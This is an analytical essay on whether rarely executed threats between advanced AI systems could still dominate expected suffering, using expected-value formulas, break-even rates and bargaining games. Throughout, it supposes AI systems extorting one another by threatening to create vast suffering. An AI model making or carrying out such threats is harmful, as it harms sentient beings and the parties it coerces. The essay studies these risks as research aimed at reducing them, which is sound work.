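# Whether rarely executed threats between advanced AI systems could still dominate expected suffering

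## The dispute: threats that are seldom carried out and the argument from scale

In the literature on conflict between advanced AI systems, a threat is a commitment by one agent to harm something another agent cares about unless that agent complies with a demand. Some researchers who study the long-term future worry that very capable AI systems could threaten each other with creating far more suffering than Earth's entire history has contained. Others doubt this, mostly because carrying out a threat is wasteful and capable agents should find a way to avoid it. Much of the dispute is about what follows if the doubters are right that threats would very rarely be carried out, since a rare event can still account for most of the expected suffering if it is bad enough.

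### How a threat does harm

Suppose system A runs a large stock of computing hardware and wants above all to preserve an archive. System B has no interest in the archive but wants half the hardware, so it commits to erasing the archive unless A hands that half over. If A gives in, B gets the hardware and the archive survives. If A refuses and B backs down, nothing changes. The archive is erased only if A refuses and B carries out the threat, in which case B has spent effort destroying something it never cared about and has gained no hardware.

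*Execution* means carrying out the threatened harm after the target refuses, and the *execution rate* is the share of serious threats that agents carry out. Successful threats and abandoned threats both lower the rate. A low execution rate is therefore compatible with a great deal of extortion, and may even result from it if targets nearly always give in.

Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, gives an example of such a threat in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals in large numbers. She doesn't have to be cruel to do this, as long as she knows what Bob minds. She could also threaten to destroy or withhold something Bob values, but a footnote suggests that threats to cause a specific harm are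 more likely, because they usually give the threatener more leverage for the same resources.

Extortion causes losses even when no threat is carried out, because resources go to whatever the threatener wants. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann distinguished this loss from the much worse one that occurs when a threat is carried out. He proposed giving an AI system an additional, meaningless goal, such as a strong aversion to any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He hoped threateners would then threaten to create such a sphere instead of targeting the system's real concerns. Baumann accepted that the system might still give in, but he wanted any threat that was carried out to produce a platinum sphere rather than a catastrophe.

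### Severity, expected disvalue and kinds of suffering

*Severity* is the amount of suffering that an executed threat creates, counting how many minds suffer, how intensely and for how long. *Expected disvalue* is the badness of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes:

expected disvalue = p₁ × b₁ + p₂ × b₂ + p₃ × b₃ + …

Each *p* is a probability, and each *b* is the badness of the corresponding outcome. If suffering is the only bad thing counted, the sum is expected suffering. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million units of suffering adds 1,000 units to the total, twice what a 50% chance of 1,000 units adds. The argument from scale is the same calculation with more extreme numbers.

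An *s-risk* is a risk of *astronomical suffering*, which is suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. According to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. Astronomical suffering would have to be many times greater than the suffering of these animals.

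DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by how they come about. *Incidental* suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. A civilisation might run vast numbers of digital workers that can suffer, simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain, or seed other planets with wildlife. *Natural* suffering occurs without any agent's intervention, for instance among animals on planets that nobody has reached. *Agential* suffering is deliberate. Its possible sources include executed threats, sadistic dictators with stable power, punishment on a huge scale, and AI training that goes wrong so that a system meant to reduce suffering tries to increase it. If executed threats dominate expected suffering, they must outweigh all these other sources combined.

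### The case for expecting almost no executions

Sceptics argue that once A has refused, B has much less reason to erase the archive than it had to appear willing to. Erasing it would have some downside for B and no longer gain it anything, because the demand has already failed. If the threat had worked, B would have had nothing to carry out. Both systems would also have preferred some bargain to the erasure of the archive, such as B getting a quarter of the hardware and leaving the archive intact. Agents capable of threatening each other across star systems should be able to find such a bargain.

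People who worry about threats concede much of this. DiGiovanni writes that an AI that could cause an s-risk through conflict would have an incentive to avoid that outcome, which is worse for all parties after the fact. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, find it puzzling that rational agents would ever end up in conflict. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's.) They also list ways of avoiding conflict that humans lack. An AI system could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival trusted its commitments, or two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to keep their treaty.

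*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on relations between humans and AGI, is more broadly optimistic. Its central claim is that power-seeking agents with clashing goals very frequently settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. The examples come partly from the natural world, where little resembles a binding commitment that the other side can verify, so they are weak evidence about threats between AI systems. They are also evidence about what usually happens, which proponents of the argument from scale don't dispute.

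The sceptic has not shown that the rate is zero. Clifton and colleagues identify several ways rational agents can still fail to settle. They may hold private information that they will not or cannot reveal, they may be unable to commit to a peace that both want, or they may bind themselves to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done. Better technology for commitment and disclosure could help with the first two, though it might arrive late. It does not remove the danger of incompatible demands, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to.

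### The reply from scale

This leaves room for the reply, which can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The execution rate is above zero.
2. An executed threat could use cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy of many stars or galaxies.
3. Severity is fat-tailed: extreme values are common enough to make up much of the average.
4. Outcomes should count in proportion to their probability times their badness.
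5. So executed threats may dominate expected disvalue, even if agents hardly ever carry them out.

Premise 1 rests on the bargaining failures just described. For premise 2, DiGiovanni points to space settlement and to AI systems that could pursue fixed goals with far more resources than any present civilisation has. He argues that the observable universe seems to contain little suffering compared with what it could contain. Premise 3 is based on a pattern seen in wars and natural disasters, where a few events account for a large part of the deaths. Premise 4 is the ordinary rule of expected value, which many people accept for everyday gambles but fewer accept when the probabilities are tiny.

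The conclusion includes "may" because the premises establish only that the rate is above zero, which could mean one in a hundred or one in a trillion trillion, and include no estimate of how much suffering will come from other sources. A proponent would have to supply both numbers to drop the "may".

### Who holds what

None of the authors discussed here drops it. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on s-risks, come closest when explaining their own priorities. They think the harm that results when powerful AI systems, or people with AI's help, threaten the things altruists care about may rank "among the largest" contributions to expected suffering. That is a strong claim, but "among the largest" is weaker than "larger than everything else combined", and the researchers say only that the harm "may" rank that high.

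The public record is a poor guide to what people privately believe, though. Forethought says public writing on threats is very limited because people who have worked on the topic are reluctant to spread what they know, since just learning about it sometimes makes threats more likely. Somebody may hold the strong conclusion and have chosen not to publish it.

Baumann has written on both sides of the question. In 2018, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, he called threats "an important form of agential s-risks" and spent the rest of the piece on how to defuse them. His later essay, *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), examines a hypothesis he calls extreme outcome dominance, on which a small share of the worst futures holds most expected suffering. One version puts more than half of it in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. He considers threats as a possible reason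 to believe the hypothesis, since they are a specific mechanism for producing an extreme future, but is largely unpersuaded. It seems to him "very unlikely that large-scale threats will materialise in the future", and he notes that people can also construct narratives of other catastrophes, such as a third world war. He does not say whether he means that agents will seldom make such threats or that they will seldom execute them. Both would lower the expected number of executed threats, but only the second concerns how often threats are carried out once made.

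The two pieces are consistent, since the argument from scale implies that something very unlikely can still deserve work. But Baumann ends the later essay by recommending that people who want to reduce future suffering devote a significant fraction of their resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He does not say that scale settles the matter.

Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, makes a similar argument using a simple model of three futures. The first contains no severe suffering, the second contains about as much as the world does now, and the third contains astronomical amounts. A worst-case focus makes sense if the gap between the second and the third is much larger than the gap between the first and the second, even after allowing for the third future's lower probability. Baumann finds it hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough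 to cancel the difference in size. This mild form of the argument from scale covers all s-risks and gives no special support to a focus on threats, which might be a small part of the third future. He also warns that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and "falling victim to Pascalian reasoning", in which tiny chances of enormous stakes determine every decision.

In his guide, DiGiovanni makes the fuller case for attending to the worst outcomes and states its assumptions. The first is that a relatively small set of factors, which people now alive can influence, accounts for large fractions of expected future suffering. The second is that moving the future from a worst case to the median would prevent many times more suffering than moving it from the median to no suffering. The third is that the worst cases are not so improbable as to be practically irrelevant, though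 he gives two general reasons to think they are very improbable: nobody has direct empirical evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future toward goals other than suffering. He lists conflict between AI systems as one of several mechanisms and does not rank it above the others.

The most recent statement, from Forethought, sounds most like the strong conclusion. Forethought writes that even small risks of executed threats "can easily eat into the expected value" of futures in which groups with different values bargain. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives the arithmetic. Suppose that executed threats take up 1 per cent of all resources and do as much harm as they can, while the other 99 per cent do as much good as they can. If a unit of resources spent on harm counts as much as a unit spent on good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of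 the best possible, a loss of 2 percentage points. If harm counts a hundred times as heavily, the sum is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

So the result depends almost entirely on how bads weigh against goods. The heavier weighting could come from a moral view on which suffering matters more than happiness, or from an empirical finding that some bads take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would compensate for them. The result also concerns the future's net value, not the share of suffering that comes from threats. A future can lose most of its net value to executed threats while most of its suffering is still incidental. The 1 per cent figure is a share of resources, not the rate at which threats are executed. The authors add that they have not studied the subject in much depth.

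### Which premise each objection targets

The bargaining objection applies first to premise 1. If capable agents nearly always settle, the execution rate may be so low that no realistic severity makes up for it. The objection also affects how premises 1 and 2 combine. The harm that the largest threats could do should be multiplied by the execution rate for those threats, which could be far below the average for all threats. A threatener has more reason to back down if carrying out the threat would take vast resources, and a target has more reason to comply if it has more to lose.

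Baumann's surrogate goals would work on premise 2 from another direction, since a threatener could still spend cosmic resources, but on platinum.

Premise 3 is open to a statistical challenge. Future suffering may be less concentrated in extreme cases than war deaths are. Even if the distribution does have a fat tail, *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that many different sources may contribute to it. Executed threats could then be a modest part of the tail.

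People who distrust estimates of very small probabilities can accept premise 1, but they reject putting a made-up figure into the multiplication that premise 4 requires. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI system refusing another's demand, so there is no record to estimate a rate from.

The fanaticism objection is that premise 4 wrongly lets a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme outcome override every sure thing, however large the product of probability and severity. Risk aversion also changes premise 4, though not always in the sceptic's favour. People who give extra weight to the worst outcomes will worry more about executed threats than expected value alone would suggest, while those who give extra weight to the chance that their own efforts achieve nothing, or do harm, have a reason to work on something else.

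A critic can also accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Digital workers, simulations and transplanted wildlife could fill the same galaxies with suffering even if no bargain fails. If that is likely enough, these sources would account for more expected suffering than executed threats.

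## What it means for rare threats to dominate, and the break-even rate

Executed threats could "dominate" in at least three senses, and each needs different evidence. The *largest-source claim* is that executed threats account for more expected suffering than any other single source. The *majority claim* is that they account for more than all other sources combined. The *outweighing claim* is that the badness of executed threats exceeds the value of everything good at stake, including the good futures that extinction or poor decisions might prevent.

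Showing that an executed threat would cause astronomical suffering isn't enough to establish any of these claims. If a civilisation filled a galaxy with minds and one in a billion of them was in pain, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. A threat that added the same amount might still account for a negligible share of the suffering in a future that spans thousands of galaxies.

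### What counts as a source

Whether threats are the largest source of expected suffering depends on how one groups the other sources. Suppose expected suffering comes to 100 units, of which executed threats account for 30, digital workers for 25, simulations for 25 and transplanted wildlife for 20. Threats are then the largest source. But DiGiovanni groups workers, simulations and wildlife together as incidental suffering, which comes to 70 units, so the same 30 units from threats rank second.

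The majority claim avoids this problem, because it doesn't matter how anyone divides the other 70 units. But it still requires a boundary between executed threats and other deliberate harm. A sadistic ruler might carry out a threat and then torment the victims far beyond what he had threatened. The excess results from cruelty, so a fair count would leave it out of the total for threats.

### The exchange rate between suffering and happiness

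The outweighing claim needs a way to compare bads with goods. Set the value of the best future that civilisation could realistically reach at 1. The good that the future will contain and the good that it will miss both come out of that total, so everything good at stake is worth 1. Let *r* be the expected share of resources that agents spend on executed threats. Let *k* be the badness of a unit of resources spent that way, relative to the goodness of the same unit spent as well as possible. The outweighing claim is true if k × r is greater than 1, so r has to exceed 1/k:

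| Badness of a unit spent on threats (k) | Share of resources that threats must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

At k = 1 the claim is false at any execution rate, because threats cannot take more than all the resources. It is easier to show that threats make the future bad on balance, because they only have to outweigh the good that remains.

Like the weighting in Forethought's 1 per cent example, k is partly moral and partly empirical. Neither suffering nor happiness has an agreed unit, so "a hundred times worse" means little until someone specifies which suffering they are comparing with which happiness.

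Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. If the most intense forms of each also take the same resources to produce, k is 1. People with this view have usually worried more about losing good futures than about creating bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), for example, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that risk-neutral utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential risk threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

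The essay rejects the principle because people can also affect how good the future is if civilisation survives. Its example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it, so a utilitarian should reject the government.

The same calculation works for threats. Suppose a policy removes that 1 per cent risk of extinction but leads agents to spend a share r of all resources on executed threats. At k = 1 the future is then worth 1 − 2r, because each unit spent on a threat does harm and is not used to do good. The policy stops being worthwhile once r exceeds 0.5 per cent. So a classical utilitarian can reject the outweighing claim and still have good reason to give up a lot to prevent threats.

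A classical utilitarian should also care about the resources lost to threats that succeed. These losses could fall mostly on people with the correct moral view if, as Forethought suggests, such people are less willing to threaten others. The losses count as lost good futures, and the execution rate doesn't include them.

The essays in Forethought's series are mostly about how good futures fall short of the best, and they barely cover futures worse than extinction. That emphasis is not evidence that such futures are negligible. Fin Moorhouse, a co-author, said in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* that they left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and that neither he nor Will MacAskill thinks them very unlikely in absolute terms.

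On suffering-focused views, k is higher. Baumann notes that many moderate versions accept that happiness can outweigh suffering in principle but disagree about how much it takes. On lexical views, no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently severe suffering, so k is effectively infinite and the outweighing claim is true if there is any chance of a threat that causes such suffering. But the same holds for every other source of severe suffering, including the torment of a single animal, so someone with a lexical view who wants to know whether threats deserve special attention has to use the majority claim instead.

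Something similar happens under the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. On this view, a lost good future is no loss to the people who would have lived in it, so the main comparison left is between sources of suffering. Baumann thinks that accepting the Asymmetry and caring about the long-term future could be enough to support a focus on s-risks.

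People with the same values can also disagree because they expect different amounts of happiness and suffering. Baumann mentions two ratios that utilitarians use. The N-ratio is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering, and the E-ratio is the number of units of happiness expected in the future for each unit of suffering. The future is good on balance if the E-ratio is higher than the N-ratio. With an N-ratio of 100, someone who expects an E-ratio of 1,000 is an optimist and someone who expects 10 is a pessimist. One argument for optimism that Baumann reports is that many people try to do good, while few besides malevolent actors want to cause harm. Threats weaken that argument because a threatener can do deliberate harm without malice.

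The exchange rate matters less if there is a limit to how much good a future can contain. That idea has some appeal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people, and suggests that, intuitively, no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of the better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction.

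If value has a ceiling, the effect of executed threats depends heavily on whether goods and bads are capped together or separately. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. Suppose, for illustration, that one galaxy of happiness is enough to reach the ceiling, that suffering has a floor of the same size, and that executed threats fill one galaxy while happiness fills the rest. If bads are subtracted from goods before the ceiling applies, the threats make no difference, because the remaining galaxies hold far more happiness than the ceiling requires. If goods and bads are capped separately, the future is worth 1 − 1 = 0. If happiness is capped separately but suffering has no floor, each additional galaxy of suffering pushes the total further below zero.

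Forethought considers separate sums the more natural method. Under this method, spending even a very small share of resources on threats would be disastrous, but a galaxy of suffering digital workers would do just as much damage.

### Calculating the break-even rate

The majority claim can be written as a formula. The expected suffering from executed threats is

contribution = p × n × q × S

Here *p* is the probability that agents make such threats at all, *n* is the expected number of serious threats if they do, *q* is the execution rate, and *S* is the mean severity of an executed threat. Let *B* be the expected suffering from all other sources. Executed threats match everything else when the contribution equals B, which happens at the break-even rate

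q* = B / (p × n × S)

The majority claim is true if the actual execution rate is above q*. The test for the largest-source claim is the same, except that B is the expected suffering from the largest rival source.

If p = 0.01 and n = 10, the expected number of serious threats is 0.1. If S, the average suffering caused by an executed threat, is 10,000 times B, then the break-even rate q* is 1 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 0.001, so threats dominate if agents carry out more than one in a thousand. If S is only 100 times B, q* is 0.1, and agents would have to carry out more than one in ten. If S is less than 10 times B, q* is above 1, and threats would not dominate even if agents carried out all of them.

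These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. People disagree even about whether p should be small. Forethought says it isn't obvious that a legal system able to prevent such threats reliably would be both stable and acceptable to everyone, which is some reason not to put p close to zero. The errors also multiply, so if p, n, S and B could each be ten times too high or too low, q* could be off by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

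The formula does make the sceptic's task clearer, because saying that capable agents would "almost never" carry out threats answers the majority claim only if that means less often than q*. A rate of one in ten thousand would be low enough in both of the examples above, but too high if S were a million times B, because the break-even rate would then be one in a hundred thousand.

S is an average over all executed threats, including those that hurt nobody. If B erases A's archive, the severity is zero (assuming the archive contains no minds). Suppose the threats that cause suffering average 10,000 times the expected suffering from other sources, but nine out of ten executed threats destroy archives or other insentient things. S falls to 1,000 times the expected suffering from other sources, and q* rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Using the average harm threatened as S would also be a mistake, since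 agents may carry out the biggest threats less often than the small ones.

### When cosmic scale cancels out

The results in these examples depend mostly on the ratio of S to B. A civilisation that spreads over a million galaxies can use them both to run digital workers and to carry out threats, so the size of the universe alone is not a reason to make this ratio enormous.

Suppose incidental suffering takes up 0.01 per cent of all resources at an intensity of 1, where intensity means suffering per unit of resources. Each executed threat uses 1 per cent of resources at an intensity of 10, p × n is again 0.1, and we ignore other sources of suffering. In a civilisation of a million galaxies, incidental suffering fills 100 galaxies and comes to 100 units, while an executed threat fills 10,000 galaxies and comes to 100,000 units. The break-even rate is 100 / (0.1 × 100,000) = 0.01. With a billion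 galaxies, both amounts of suffering are a thousand times larger, so the break-even rate is still 0.01.

The number of galaxies appears in both S and B, so it cancels:

q* = (incidental share × incidental intensity) / (p × n × threat share × threat intensity)

This also means the argument doesn't depend on space settlement. Baumann notes that even a future confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings, and the same ratio applies there.

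The ratio is sensitive to its other inputs. All the figures below are illustrations, with p × n at 0.1 and incidental suffering at an intensity of 1:

| Share of resources with incidental suffering | Share used by each executed threat | Intensity of threatened suffering | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

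Probably the best reason to expect a low break-even rate is that executed threats may cause more intense suffering than other sources do. A digital worker's suffering is a side effect of its design, whereas a threatener may look for whatever the target will find worst per unit of resources. Forethought argues that the worst experiences seem far worse than most others, and cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence for ratios of 10 or 1,000. However, the survey was preliminary and covered human experiences, and minds built to suffer could fall far outside the human range.

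The example also shows that the outweighing claim can require much more than the majority claim. With the original inputs and an execution rate of 0.01, executed threats cause as much expected suffering as incidental causes do, but they take up an expected 0.001 per cent of resources. To outweigh everything good at stake, a unit of resources used on executed threats would have to be more than 100,000 times as bad as a well-used unit is good.

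The clearest case in which scale does not cancel is a future with almost no suffering from other sources. Baumann reports that some optimists expect advanced technology to let people get what they want without making anything suffer. If they are right, expected suffering from other sources might be little more than what Earth produces before that technology arrives. That amount does not grow as civilisation spreads, but the harm from an executed threat does. q* is then inversely proportional to the size of the civilisation, and the original argument from scale works.

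A very low break-even rate, however, requires a lot of confidence that the future will contain little incidental suffering, because B is an expectation and even a modest chance of a worse future keeps it high. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the future contains no incidental suffering and a 1 per cent chance that 0.01 per cent of resources host it, as before. The break-even rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. This is a large drop, but the rate still levels off as the civilisation grows, because a small part of B grows with it.

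A civilisation that hates suffering enough to abolish it is an attractive target for threats, just as Bob is because he cares about animals. The concern that lowers B could therefore raise p or n, either of which would lower the break-even rate. But a civilisation coordinated enough to abolish incidental suffering might also be able to stop threats.

Cancellation can fail in smaller ways too. Digital workers may multiply with industry, and transplanted wildlife with the number of settled planets, but researchers who simulate the evolution of life might need only a limited number of simulations, however many galaxies they own. If most incidental suffering were limited in this way, extra scale would favour threats. Splitting a larger civilisation between more agents, each with a smaller share of the resources to threaten with, would have the opposite effect unless the number of threats grew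 at least as fast as their size shrank. Ten threats that would each use 1 per cent of resources count the same in the formula as a thousand that would each use 0.01 per cent.

### What the three-future comparison establishes

Baumann's three futures (suffering-free, present-level and astronomical), which he adapted from Lukas Gloor, can make the majority claim look better supported than it is. If the present-level future contains one unit of suffering and has a probability of 50 per cent, turning it into a suffering-free one would prevent an expected 0.5 units. If the astronomical future contains a million units and has a probability of 0.1 per cent, turning it into a present-level one would prevent an expected 1,000 or so. With these severities, the astronomical future remains the greater concern until its probability falls to about one in two million.

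Many people will feel that abolishing suffering altogether must be worth more than this. Baumann suspects that this feeling comes from proportion dominance, a bias that makes helping ten out of ten people seem more important than helping ten out of a hundred. Going from 10 units of suffering to none can feel like a greater achievement than going from 100 to 90, though both prevent 10 units. He adds that an illusion of control might bias people in the other direction, by leading them to overrate their influence over the worst scenarios.

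The comparison makes a good case that expected suffering does not come mainly from futures that resemble the present. Baumann's scenarios only have to be plausible and significantly worse in expectation than something like the suffering of wild animals on Earth; they don't have to be very extreme. But the majority claim is about what causes the suffering, which the comparison doesn't cover.

If the astronomical future's probability of 0.1 per cent is split into 0.09 per cent for incidental suffering and 0.01 per cent for executed threats, with a million units in either case, executed threats contribute 100 expected units. Although this is 200 times as much as the present-level future contributes, it is only about a tenth of the total, because B also includes 900 units of astronomical incidental suffering and so comes to 900.5. For the majority claim to be true at these probabilities, futures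 with executed threats would have to contain more than nine times as much suffering from threats as the other astronomical futures contain from incidental causes.

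## How the execution rate depends on the size of the threat

An agent willing to erase a rival's archive may still refuse to fill a galaxy with suffering. If so, an execution rate based mostly on small threats is a poor predictor of how often large ones are carried out, and the argument from scale depends on the large ones.

### Multiplying two averages

Let S now stand for the suffering that a single threat would create if the threatener executed it, and let Q be the probability that this happens. The expected suffering per threat is the average of Q × S, which splits into two parts:

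E[QS] = E[Q] × E[S] + Cov(Q, S)

Here E means the average over all serious threats. The covariance, Cov(Q, S), is negative if agents tend to execute large threats less often than small ones, and positive if they tend to execute large ones more often. Multiplying the average rate by the average severity gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose 90 per cent of threats have a severity of 1, and agents execute 10 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent have a severity of 1,000, and agents execute 0.01 per cent of those. The average rate is about 9 per cent and the average severity is 100.9, so the naive product is about 9.1. The true value is

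(0.9 × 0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000) = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

The naive product is about ninety times too high. Almost every threat that agents execute in this example is small, so the average severity of an executed threat is only about 1.1.

The naive product can also underestimate the true value. If agents executed 10 per cent of the large threats and 0.01 per cent of the small ones, the naive product would be about 1.0 and the true value about 10. This could happen if the systems able to make the largest threats were also the best at binding themselves to carry them out.

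A threat's contribution to expected suffering is its severity times its chance of execution. Larger threats therefore contribute less than smaller ones only if the chance falls faster than the severity rises, so the sceptic has to show more than that agents execute large threats less often. In the first example, the large threats are a thousand times worse than the small ones and agents execute them a thousand times less often, so each threat of either size contributes 0.1.

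### A game in which the rate has to fall

Targets also affect the execution rate, because a threatener can only execute a threat if the target refuses to comply. A simple game, invented for illustration, shows how large this effect can be.

A threatener makes a demand of a target. If the target concedes, it loses d and the interaction ends. If it refuses, it suffers harm S with probability c and otherwise loses nothing. The target knows all three numbers and wants to minimize its expected loss, so it refuses only if c × S is below d.

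If the target concedes, the threatener has nothing to execute, so the expected harm from execution is zero. If the target refuses, the expected harm from execution is c × S, which is less than d. The expected harm from execution per threat, in the target's terms, therefore stays below d however large S is.

The execution rate for threats of size S is therefore below d/S. If the target loses 10 units by conceding (d = 10), it will defy a threat of 100 units only when the chance of execution is below 10 per cent. For a threat of 10,000 units the limit is 0.1 per cent, and for a million units it is 0.001 per cent. Because the limit on the rate is inversely proportional to the size of the threat, a larger threat doesn't raise the limit on expected harm. This holds even if the threatener has no reluctance to carry out its threats. Executed harm stays low because targets concede when the stakes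 are high, which means that the extortion succeeds.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, analysed a very similar game. The target either gives in and loses R, or refuses, after which the threatener decides whether to inflict a harm of T. If both sides know that following through would leave the threatener worse off, it never does so, and the target never gives in. In Baumann's second version, some threateners gain from following through, for instance in reputation, and the target can't tell which ones. The target now gives in if R is less than T times the probability of facing such a threatener. Otherwise it refuses, and threateners sometimes carry out the threat.

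The condition for refusing is the same as in the simpler game, so the bound holds here too. Baumann was instead interested in how much bargaining power a target loses by adopting a surrogate goal. He concluded that a target can't make this loss arbitrarily small while keeping a high probability that threats will be aimed at the surrogate, but that the surrogate might still be worthwhile if T is large. But if the target is well informed, the bound means that the chance of execution has to shrink as T grows, so the expected harm that a surrogate could remove never exceeds R.

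How much the bound helps the sceptic depends on the size of the demand. In the earlier example of a million galaxies, threats matched incidental suffering at an execution rate of 1 per cent, and each threat would have filled 10,000 galaxies. Suppose the target regards a galaxy filled with this suffering as 100 times as bad as the loss of a galaxy it owns. The whole threat is then as bad, in its eyes, as losing a million galaxies, and it will refuse as follows:

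| Galaxies demanded | Target refuses if the chance of execution is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |

If threateners ask for fewer than 10,000 galaxies, or 1 per cent of everything there is, well-informed targets will keep the execution rate below break-even. If they ask for more, the bound no longer rules out threats dominating expected suffering.

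### Where the bound gives way

Threateners have a reason to demand more as their threats get worse. The most a target in the game would give up is c × S, so a threatener that can do ten times the harm can demand ten times as much, until it is demanding everything the target has. The target may also lose more by conceding than the demand itself. If conceding 10 units invites nine more demands of the same size, then d is 100, and the target will refuse even when execution is up to ten times as likely.

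The bound also assumes that the target knows c. Suppose S is 50,000, d is 10, and the target thinks the chance of execution is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The target expects to lose 5 units by refusing, so it refuses. The true expected loss is 500, or fifty times d. A target that makes the opposite mistake concedes, and the threatener doesn't execute the threat, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

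The bound holds on average if targets' probability estimates are accurate across many threats, even if they misjudge individual ones. For example, threateners would carry out about 1 in 10,000 of the threats that targets give a 1 in 10,000 chance of being carried out. But targets would need a very long record of refused threats to become that accurate, and large threats may be too rare to provide one.

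Others can exploit a target that does respond to tiny probabilities by making implausible threats. This gives the target a reason to commit in advance to refusing all threats, in the hope that few agents will then make any. Suppose an agent that always concedes would face 1,000 threats and lose 10 units to each, for a total loss of 10,000. If it commits to refusing, only one threatener goes ahead, with a threat of a million units and a 0.5 per cent chance of execution. The commitment halves the agent's expected loss to 5,000, but the remaining threat has an expected harm 500 times as large as the loss from conceding to it.

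A weaker bound still holds in this case if the agent has compared refusing everyone with conceding to everyone. An agent that chooses well between these policies will refuse only if it expects to lose no more than it would by conceding, so the expected harm from all executed threats together stays below 10,000. But an AI system might refuse threats because its training happened to reward stubbornness, or because its developers thought giving in was dishonourable. The expected harm could then exceed what it would have lost by conceding.

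Even a perfectly informed and flexible target protects only what it cares about. If it counts a unit of suffering as a thousandth of a unit of its own losses, it will refuse a demand that would lose it 10 units even if refusing leads to an expected 9,999 units of suffering. A threatener probably wouldn't use suffering to pressure such a target, but might cause it anyway. For example, it might threaten to make unauthorised copies of a target that is desperate to prevent them but doesn't mind whether they suffer. This may be the most serious limit on the bound in practice, because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

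Finally, a threat could cause suffering even after the target concedes, because a threatener that has already built the means to create vast suffering could set them off by mistake. This would not count as an execution, since the target did not refuse. There is no obvious reason for the chance of such an error to fall proportionally as the threatened harm grows.

### Why capable agents might still fail to settle

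Outside the game, the two sides could also bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why bargaining should work between rational states and why it sometimes doesn't. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would be better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

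If state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the costs of war to A and B are c_A and c_B as shares of what is at stake, both would rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. This range exists as long as war has some cost, the issue is divisible, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. It widens as the costs of war rise.

Clifton and colleagues apply the same standard to AI systems, calling conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for all the agents involved. An executed threat usually meets this standard by a wide margin because the harm to the target is large. But the threatener may lose little by carrying it out, so it may have much less reason than a state at war to look for an alternative.

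**Private information.** In Fearon's example, if each state is certain that it would win, each expects war to be worth $80 to it, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Rational agents with the same evidence should agree on their chances, so if they disagree in this way, at least one knows something the other does not. They could share what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or resolve, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

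Threats can also be executed when the threatener is fully committed and both sides calculate correctly, because the threatener may not know how much the target would lose. Suppose half of all targets would lose 10 units if a threat were executed and half would lose 4, and the threatener can't tell them apart. It has bound itself to execute the threat if the target refuses, and would lose 1 unit by doing so. If it demands slightly less than 4 units, every target complies and it gains about 4. If it demands slightly less than 10, half the targets comply and its expected gain is about 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. So it makes the larger demand and executes the threat half the time.

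If every number in this example is a million times larger, the threatener makes the same choice and the execution rate is still one half, because the demand has grown as fast as the threatened harm. The bound holds in both versions, because the targets that refuse lose 4 rather than almost 10. I think this example is the clearest reason not to assume that larger stakes alone will make executions rarer.

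AI systems might solve this by showing each other their code. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that earlier research on mutually transparent programs mostly assumed that the programs had no private information, although private information is a common cause of failed cooperation. They suggest that greater transparency might also help with private information. One practical difficulty is proving that the code a system discloses is the code it runs. Another, specific to threats, is that a target that reveals what it would hate most also tells the threatener what to threaten.

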